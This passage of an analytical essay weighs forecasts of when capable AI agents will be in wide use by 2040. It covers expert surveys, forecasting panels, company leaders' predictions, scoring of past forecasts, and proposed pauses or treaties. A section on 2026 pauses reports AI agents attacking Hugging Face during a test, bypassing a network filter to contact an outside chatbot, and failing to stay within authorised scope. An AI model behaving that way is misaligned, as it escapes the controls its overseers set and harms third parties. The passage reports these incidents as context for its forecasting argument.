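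The FAOL answers are a warning even about worker-level agents, which need no robots, because the same community is much more cautious when it thinks about actual jobs.

### How the method of pooling moves the date

AI Impacts combines its respondents' forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the average is 32% and the median is 5%.

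For the next few decades, many people give full automation of labor (FAOL) a very low probability and a minority give it a high one, so the average is well above the median. For later dates, most people think FAOL is likely, but a few who think it almost impossible pull the average below the median. The average probability does not reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski also treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of one event and merges the answers. Together, his changes give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The chance by 2040 is therefore below 20%, compared with about 37% in the survey's original HLMI result.

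He has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very little confidence that using the median is. The average is the right figure for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be correct, while the median better describes a typical researcher's view. Neither shows how widely respondents disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

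### A panel that allows for expensive AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

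The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen if it did. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
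- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, which implies a 50% chance by then. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (80% × 50%).

| By the end of | Experts' chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
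|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this will ever happen. If it does, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, so the overall chance reaches about 40% in those years. The experts' overall chance passes 50% around 2057.

These products are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and their conditional chances by 2050 are 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panelists' overall chances are 19%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 25%. If the first and third panelists swapped their conditional answers, the product of the medians would still be 40%, but the median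 overall chance would be 47.5%.

The 20% chance before 2040 is probably too low for worker-level agents. An agent that matched the typical accountant, lawyer and analyst would fail LEAP's test if it could not beat the top tenth of them, or if it was poor at just one desk-based occupation. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count either. LEAP's definition is looser only on cost, because it allows five times a professional's wage, which few employers would pay for routine work.

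LEAP has also asked panelists how important AI will be by 2040, having them divide their probability among the levels of a scale that ranks credit cards as a technology of the decade and electricity as a technology of the century. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would rank with electricity or higher, including a 35% chance that it would be at least as important as agriculture.

A technology cannot rival electricity unless it is widely used, so the 70% figure suggests that most experts expect AI to be widely used by then. But they might be thinking of tools that help people with their work. The outcome behind the 35% figure is harder to imagine without agents that can do most skilled work.

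Experts changed their views only slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, although agents improved quickly in those months. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on this ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's near-term forecasts were also cautious. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Shortly before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, or six to ten months at the four- and seven-month doubling times used earlier. The experts therefore either expected progress to slow sharply or had not yet accounted for the newest results.

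### The disputed question about rapid progress

The wording of LEAP's questions caused a dispute in 2025. LEAP's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader objected in the comments that the post had misreported the answers.

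Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the world in 2030, and the institute later reworded its summary to make this clear. A predicted share is not a probability; if every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all think a majority for "rapid" almost impossible.

The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority of panelists will call a system AGI. But the answer still depends on what panelists will accept as AGI, and experts may argue about that for years after a system meets the definition.

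### What would settle the Metaculus questions

Forecasters on Metaculus can give dates for two versions of AGI and revise their predictions at any time. Each question lists tests that a single system must pass, so nobody has to judge whether the system is "really" general.

The easier version, called weakly general AI, requires a system to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The harder version requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, written tests in many subjects and a set of programming problems. The system must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions.

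Neither version involves doing a job. A system could pass the easier version but be unable to keep a company's books, so that version's date may be too early for worker-level agents. The harder version's date may be too late because of the model car task, since a worker-level agent needs no hands. Slow progress in robotics could keep its median date late even if agents had taken over most office work.

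Clear criteria make a forecasting question easier to settle, but forecasters then have to predict details that matter little to employers. For example, someone may have to run an unusual test on a leading model before the question can be settled, and a delay in running that test would push back the date just as slow progress in AI would.

### What company leaders predict

The people who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told WSJ Magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) traces how his estimate has changed.

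| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate for AGI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | five to ten years away |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly sooner |
| October 2026 | two to three years away, so 2028 or 2029 |

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that reports disagree about some of Hassabis's other statements this year. But his earliest date for AGI moved two years closer in less than a year.

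Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he illustrates this with an "Einstein test". In The Free Press Journal's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it could work out general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a version in which the training knowledge stops at 1901 and the system must come up with Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Few skilled workers could pass either version, so on his view worker-level agents should exist by 2029 at the latest. His definition does not include cost or adoption.

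Hassabis has a large stake in AI's success. He is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chairs DeepMind's board. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion this year to develop its AI and its medicines. He has also said that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. He gave his two-to-three-year range in an interview without a probability, so nobody can tell whether he thinks 2029 is 50% or 90% likely.

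Other leaders use different standards. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the release of GPT-6 Astra might begin the AGI era. Yet OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. If Astra counts as AGI, the term no longer implies an agent that can do most of a skilled job.

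### Early dates from outside the companies

Some people who don't run AI companies also expect AGI soon. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

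That puts two-thirds of the sample at 2031 or earlier. The sample is small, so the true share among similar researchers could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and those who answered may not be typical of the field. The definition also omits cost and does not require the system to do a whole job.

In the same survey, 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% expected AGI within five years or said it already exists. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, so not everyone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary expects AGI to come late.

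Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a forecast for AGI in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is close to a worker-level agent. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Spreading the probability evenly between 2034 and 2045 gives about a 61% chance of AGI before 2040.

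Unusually, Alexander also forecasts the deployment lag, which he measures from the arrival of that AI to the time when AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the lag will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, but AI has so far spread faster.

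Combining his two forecasts gives a chance of just over one in four that AI will do half of knowledge work before 2040. The calculation treats the date and the lag as independent and assumes that few lags fall just above ten years. He gives no figures for that range because he expects other changes to have made the question irrelevant by then. His standard for wide use is high, since many firms could use agents routinely well before agents do half the work. Even so, his forecast shows that someone can think AGI more likely than not by 2034 and still doubt that it will do most office work by 2040.

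LEAP's experts expect AI that only assists workers to be in wide use sooner. Portfolio reports that they think generative AI will assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%.

### Who gives early dates, and why

| Forecasters | What they dated | Median | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 | about 37% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2116 | about 12% |
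| The same researchers, pooled by Adamczewski | Tasks and occupations together | 2073 | under 20% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Every task (HLMI) | 2042 | just under 50% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 2057 | about 20% |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | about 61% |

Differences in definition explain only some of these gaps. LEAP's experts answered more than a year after the AI researchers, and their definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. These differences should all make their date earlier than the one for HLMI, but it is later. The need for a majority to agree could partly explain why.

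The pooling method probably accounts for more of the gap between 2042 and 2057. AI Impacts averages probabilities, while LEAP reports medians, and in Adamczewski's analysis the average is well above the median for dates as early as 2040.

People inside the companies also know things that outsiders do not, because they work with models months before release. This gap may widen. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. If that happened, outsiders' forecasts would lag behind the real state of the technology, and so would wide deployment.

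However, technical knowledge does not by itself lead people to predict very early dates. Field's interviewees agreed that agents would progress from assistants to autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. In LEAP, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median than the experts. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

Selection could skew forecasts toward early dates even if everyone were honest and equally well informed, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to join a company trying to build it or to spend time forecasting it on Metaculus. Forecasts also differ by background, for reasons that are harder to explain. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

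Early dates help company leaders attract investors and staff, which is a reason to discount their forecasts. But a steady incentive to sound optimistic would make a leader's dates consistently early, and would not explain why Hassabis's have changed. Superforecasters, who have no comparable stake, also raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. New evidence is the simplest explanation for both changes, though this does not show that the revised forecasts are correct.

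## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

We can't check forecasts for 2040 yet, but many of the people who made them also predicted events for earlier dates, and some of those dates have passed. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly on tests of ability than it did. Several prominent people made the opposite mistake and announced too soon that AI would replace workers.

### The tournament of 2022

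In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity, including AI. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar gives the median answers in a summary she wrote with the institute.

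| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 11% by 2040 for the superforecasters and about 28% for the AI experts. These samples are tiny, and Bostrom could give his verdict years before or after agents can do skilled work. More people answered a follow-up survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave AGI in this sense a 13% chance by 2070, less than they had given Bostrom's verdict by 2050, so their answers depended heavily on the wording.

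The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by 2025. Four were about AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
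| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, with a median forecast of 0.32 million tonnes against an actual figure of 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the experts.

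Neither individual forecasters nor their pooled median beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. This somewhat supports projections of computing power and time horizons, at least over a few years. But the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts from LEAP, the institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. The table combines his figures with the institute's own for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, was higher than most panelists'.

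| Measure | Forecast | Result | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | over three years |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% around the end of 2025 | about five years |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 | eight months |
| Run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least five months |
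| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | unknown |

The Forecasting Research Institute and Todd both report that the programming forecast was too low, but they differ on by how much. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and 53% would be eight. The problems also change over time, which may explain the difference. Both scores are far above the forecast, but so few problems are weak evidence of how much programming ability improved.

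The errors in forecasts of test scores look larger in years than they really are. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step for AI as going from 10% to 20%. Scores therefore rise slowly at first and then quickly, and anyone who expects equal gains each year will be off by years midway through the rise. He also says he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

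The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to check the result. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude have since proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

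That survey's median date for machines that do *every* task better than people was 2042, twelve years before its date for solving a single famous problem. The two dates cannot both be right, and the 2054 date was probably not carefully considered. It would therefore be a mistake to move every date from the survey 28 years earlier.

People who followed AI closely made much more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

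| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

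These forecasters were close on most of the tests but too optimistic about SWE-bench. Although they were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, they expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved.

### How fast the world has moved compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* laid out a month-by-month scenario, so its forecasters could check it against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a *pace*. At a pace of 100%, events happen on the scenario's schedule, and at 50% they take twice as long. For example, the scenario had AI companies reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of roughly a third.

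By this method, progress on the numerical predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If the pace stays constant, it converts any date in the scenario into a new one:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

The scenario, published around April 2025 (2025.25), has an automated coder arriving at the start of 2027. If progress after publication runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the arrival moves to the middle of 2027, and at 65% it moves to the end of that year. The group thought even the end of 2027 was too early, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the next few years.

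The single figure for overall pace combines very different results. OpenAI's run-rate revenue reached $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace forecast in one version and 66% of the pace in another, which the group had originally published with an error in the graph.

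The measure works worst for AI's uplift to software research. Suppose the forecasters had expected uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and later decided that it had risen from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift grew as much as they expected, but the measure gives a pace of zero because it ended where they thought it had started. Something similar happened in the real grading. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group warned readers not to conclude that uplift had grown only 17% as fast as predicted, because the growth was about right and the starting point was wrong.

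In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to 70–90%, partly because it changed its method by dropping its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench. Its biggest error was expecting much more public concern about AI than there was. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

The time-horizon forecast in *AI 2027* will probably prove less accurate for 2026 than for 2025, because the scenario has progress speeding up. A central version of the forecast put the 80% horizon at about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's figure for April was 3.1 hours, and doubling every four months would bring it to only about 12 hours by December. Naam adds that agents fall much further short of *AI 2027* on real research tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests.

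One measure has since moved the other way. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. But uplift, a closely related quantity, scored poorly in both gradings, so it is too soon to say whether the scenario was early or late about AI-assisted research.

### Predictions that came too early

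AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed. The one correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the oldest of the failed predictions. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". But the number of radiologists in the US rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. These figures measure employment, while Hinton was predicting how well machines would perform. If his claim is read as a prediction about jobs, it is at least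 five years late.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more careful forecast in January 2025, when he said the first agents might that year "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Programmers did start to rely on agents in 2025, so he was close to right about agents joining the workforce. But agents had still not materially changed the output of most companies by August 2026, when McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had not risen.

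The ledger also marks Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as missed. How far off he was depends on whose code is counted. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. This was a remark, not a measurement, but if it is accurate, Amodei was off by at most a few weeks about his own company. He was much further off about programmers elsewhere, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job.

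Observer also reported a stronger claim Amodei made that same month, that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. The twelve months end in January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was the furthest off. Eleven months after that deadline, the two leading models could not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, although AI had by then surpassed most mathematicians at some kinds of problem.

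Todd suggests reading company leaders' forecasts of six months as six to eighteen months. If longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as predicted, Demis Hassabis's two to three years for AGI would become two to nine, or 2035 at the latest. However, Todd based the rule on short forecasts during a period of rapid progress, and Hinton's five-year forecast has already taken ten years.

### Whether AI's abilities outrun its effect on jobs

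These results seem to show that people underestimate how well AI will do on tests but expect it to replace workers sooner than it does. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has similarly said that models become impressive as fast as people who forecast early dates expect, but useful only as fast as people who forecast late dates expect.

The pattern has exceptions on both sides. Two groups of forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench. AI revenue, a sign that customers find AI useful, grew faster than nearly everyone predicted. AI also helped with a larger share of work tasks than most LEAP members had forecast.

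The apparent contrast may also partly reflect who made the predictions. Most of the forecasts about tests came from panels and surveys, while the failed forecasts about work came from company leaders and famous researchers. When the panels forecast effects on work, they did not predict them too early. Todd says most LEAP forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

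Forecasting panels underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would spend on it, but they judged its effect on jobs correctly. This would happen if wide use lags behind capability, or if tests exaggerate how much of a job AI can do. The forecasting record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and neither is a reason to expect wide deployment earlier by as much as the forecasters missed on tests.

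### How much the record should change a forecast for 2040

The 2022 tournament shows that a few successes are only weak evidence that one group forecasts better than another. If its four AI results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which is the ratio between the products of the probabilities each group gave. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so they were far from independent. If they count as only one observation, the ratio is about 3, the fourth root of 65.

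Someone who trusted both groups equally would start with a 19% chance of AGI by 2040, halfway between their estimates. A ratio of 3 raises that to about 23%, and a ratio of 65 to about 27%. Reweighting can't raise the probability above the more optimistic group's estimate, even though both groups underestimated AI progress on tests. Justifying a higher probability would require evidence about AI itself.

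Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who will be right in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, though it did not test their dates for AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how closely those scores relate to real work. Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 in that survey, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but his accuracy in predicting test scores does not confirm his dates for AGI.

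Neither the forecasting surveys nor the ledger is a fair sample of what people expected. The surveys favour tests with a clear score, and developers work to raise those scores. The ledger collects the most publicised predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Almost no forecasts about agents doing whole jobs, the most relevant subject here, have been scored.

Nearly all of the results also come from one period of unusually fast progress, in which developers added reinforcement learning and bought computing power at a rate that they may be unable to sustain after 2028. Within that period, forecasters moved their dates later, then earlier again. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the chance of full automation of AI research within three years at about half of what it had seemed at the start of the year. When Kokotajlo also moved his dates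 later, the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the forecast of AGI in 2027 had never had a sound basis. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes many experts returning to very early dates in early 2026, and by November Kokotajlo's group again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Forecasts that change this much in response to a few months of news are not a reliable way to predict an event thirteen years away.

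Some adjustment for past errors is still reasonable. The invented broad forecast from the start gave a 33% chance of capable agents before 2040 and, with a five-year deployment lag, a 16% chance of wide use. Moving every capability date three years earlier would raise the chance of capable agents to about 43% and, if employers still took five years to adopt them, the chance of wide use to about 26%. If employers were less prepared because the agents arrived earlier, and the lag grew to eight years, the chance of wide use would remain at 16%.

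The errors on revenue support an earlier deployment date better than the errors on tests do, because revenue already reflects what customers have adopted. The revenue errors were also smaller, at five months or more for LEAP's superforecasters. The tournament's next questions fall due in 2030 and will provide a firmer check. One is about the share of people in the developed countries of the OECD who are working or looking for work.

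## What could delay the date, and how forecasters allow for it

Nearly all the dates given so far assume that AI development continues without a long interruption. People could interrupt it deliberately, through a company's decision, a law or a treaty. A war, a financial crash or a pandemic could also interrupt it without anyone intending it.

A delay changes the answer for 2040 only if it pushes wide use past the end of 2039. Suppose employers would take five years to adopt agents that match skilled workers. If such agents would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, wide use would come at the end of 2033, and only a delay of more than six years would push it past 2039. If they would otherwise arrive at the end of 2034, a delay of one month would be enough.

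### The pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted their own work in 2026 after agents broke out of controlled tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

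OpenAI halted work again in September after an agent in training got round a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. This time it paused most training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). By November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

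These interruptions lasted weeks, but it would probably take years of delay to push the date past 2040. They also did little to slow progress that year. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, even though the company had paused some of its training that summer.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a longer slowdown, one that would add a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators do not slow development unless someone acts on what they find, and neither company has promised to slow down on its own.

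The US government has refused to impose a slowdown (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). A company that slows down voluntarily therefore risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

In Todd's scenarios, delaying every path to capable agents has the same effect as lengthening the deployment lag, so the effect is easy to calculate. With a five-year lag and no major pause, his figures gave about a 65% chance of wide use before 2040.

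| Delay to capable agents | Chance of wide use before 2040 |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 1 month | just under 65% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 55% |
| 5 years | 40% |
| 7 years | about 15% |

The slowdown that Amodei wants would therefore lower the chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Even a five-year delay would leave the chance at 40%, because that is the probability Todd gives to agents arriving by about the end of 2029. The table applies only if the delay begins before agents are capable. A research pause starting in 2031 would not hold back agents that had existed since 2029 unless governments also stopped employers from using them.

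### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is Plan A, from *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, from 2030 to 2040. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes 2030 as the year by which Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, saw roughly even odds of fully automated AI research when the group began the project.

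In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how each side could check on the other in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments would send inspectors to them and track every new chip. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could monitor. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of all chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to develop.

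From the early 2030s, the governments would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. AI companies would have to publish their research, which would let competitors in many countries catch up.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues think Plan A is unlikely, putting the chance of it or something like it at 5–20%, according to a summary of his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The US and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but holding talks is a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres.

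### When agents would be in wide use under Plan A

Delaying superintelligence by ten years would not delay agents that match skilled workers by as much. In the scenario, millions of AI agents already work alongside 165 million Americans in 2027, according to the marketing-education company SmarterX. By the mid-2030s, AI is as good as the best human experts and can do most white-collar jobs. The US government starts paying everyone a dividend in 2033 to replace lost wages, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

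In this scenario, wide use must therefore come well before 2037, because a country could not lose most of its jobs to AI without it. A date between about 2033 and 2035 fits the events best. That is perhaps three to five years later than in a world where AI research is fully automated in 2030, but still several years before 2040.

The agreement would not make chips scarce either. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in the production of robots and computing power, which is faster than the world's total AI compute has been growing. Under Plan A, developers would have to stop improving the agents at some point, but companies could still run more of them.

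However, the scenario assumes a very short deployment lag. In it, the US economy grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, which would be impossible if firms took a decade to reorganise. The LessWrong reviewer thinks 30–60% is more likely because of the restrictions they expect, though even that is far above historical growth rates. If the deal held back worker-level agents until the end of 2033, employers would have six years to adopt them before 2040, which is enough for a lag of three to five years but not ten.

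The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the agreement but presents the plan's effects as real predictions. The employment figure is therefore some evidence of what its forecasters expect capable AI to do to jobs. But the figure depends on the same group's judgement as its early dates for automated research, so it does not independently support those dates.

### How long a deal could hold

Alexander gives several reasons why an agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two. Governments often abandon arms-control treaties. The last one limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could secretly develop dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups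 develop it too.

An agreement that collapsed after five years might delay agents by much less than five years, because developers could make up some of the lost time quickly. Kokotajlo expects chips to keep accumulating during a deal, so developers would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power when they started racing again. Plan A tries to preserve the full delay by having each side destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down.

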